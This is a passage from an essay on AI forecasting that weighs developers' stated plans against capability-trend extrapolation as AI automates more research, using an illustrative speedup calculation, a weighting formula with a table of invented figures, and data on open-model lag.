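Harder tests would solve only part of the problem, because the process that produces the trend may also change. Every capability trend comes from a period when people did most of the research. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, Davidson guessed that better software had driven about half of the previous five years' progress. He counted everything except computing power as software, including algorithms and data. He thought software progress might become about ten times as fast once AI could fully automate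 AI research, unless diminishing returns or other bottlenecks prevented it.

If half of all progress sped up tenfold and the other half stayed the same, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. A task horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. At 5.5 times that rate, it would double more than sixteen times in a year and grow about 90,000-fold. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether task horizons would respond that way or whether the fast period would last a year. But a forecaster can't tell from past scores whether to expect a factor of 8 or 90,000.

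Progress could also stall. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no sign of the curves flattening, but an S-curve would also show no flattening while far below its ceiling.

Stated intentions can reveal planned changes to how AI progress happens, which a curve fitted to old scores cannot. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher. The announcement doesn't show whether the attempt will work, but it gives forecasters a reason to widen the range around their extrapolation.

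### Which gets worse faster

Since advanced AI makes both kinds of evidence less reliable, showing that intentions become less accurate isn't enough. They have to lose accuracy *faster* than trends do. When the two errors are unrelated, the earlier formula for the best weight on the intention simplifies to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+(I/T)^2}$$

where $I$ and $T$ are again the typical errors of the intention and the trend. Only their ratio matters. With invented figures:

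| Effect of advanced AI | Error of the intention | Error of the trend | Best weight on the intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 2 years | 0.20 |
| Doubles both errors | 8 years | 4 years | 0.20 |
| Triples the intention's, doubles the trend's | 12 years | 4 years | 0.10 |
| Doubles the intention's, triples the trend's | 8 years | 6 years | 0.36 |

In the last row, intentions have become much worse evidence than they used to be and still deserve nearly twice as much weight.

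There is little evidence on which row is realistic. If one developer's aims were losing predictive value because others were catching up, open-weight models' lag behind the frontier should be shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the lag narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. But *How far behind are open models* finds that it was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. These differences are small and the methods vary, so the lag may not have changed much.

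As AI does more of the research, both developers' stated plans and capability trends could become less accurate predictors. Plans should become less accurate because people would carry out fewer of the steps, and the trend would break if AI also sped up progress. The trend's error would perhaps grow more, because executives would at least know that they had handed over the work.

The forecasts we can already check don't show whether intentions become less informative as AI becomes more capable, either. METR's 2025 trend was about thirteen months too late, and Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was at least eight months too early. Two misses in opposite directions aren't enough to tell which kind of error is growing faster.

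Whether intentions become less informative as AI becomes more capable may also depend on what is being forecast. Capability trends have been useful for predicting when a capability will arrive, so they could become less useful for that. They have never helped much in predicting what kind of system will be built or how it will be used, so intentions could become considerably less accurate on those questions and still be a better guide than trends.

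Better evidence should be available within a few years. Anthropic says it will publish its automation figures regularly. Every January, forecasters could record two one-year forecasts, one based on the company's plans and one on the trend, and then see which errors grow as Claude's share of the research rises. If Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by 2029 and the company's one-year plans still come true about as often as they did in 2026, it will be hard to argue that automated research makes those plans uninformative.
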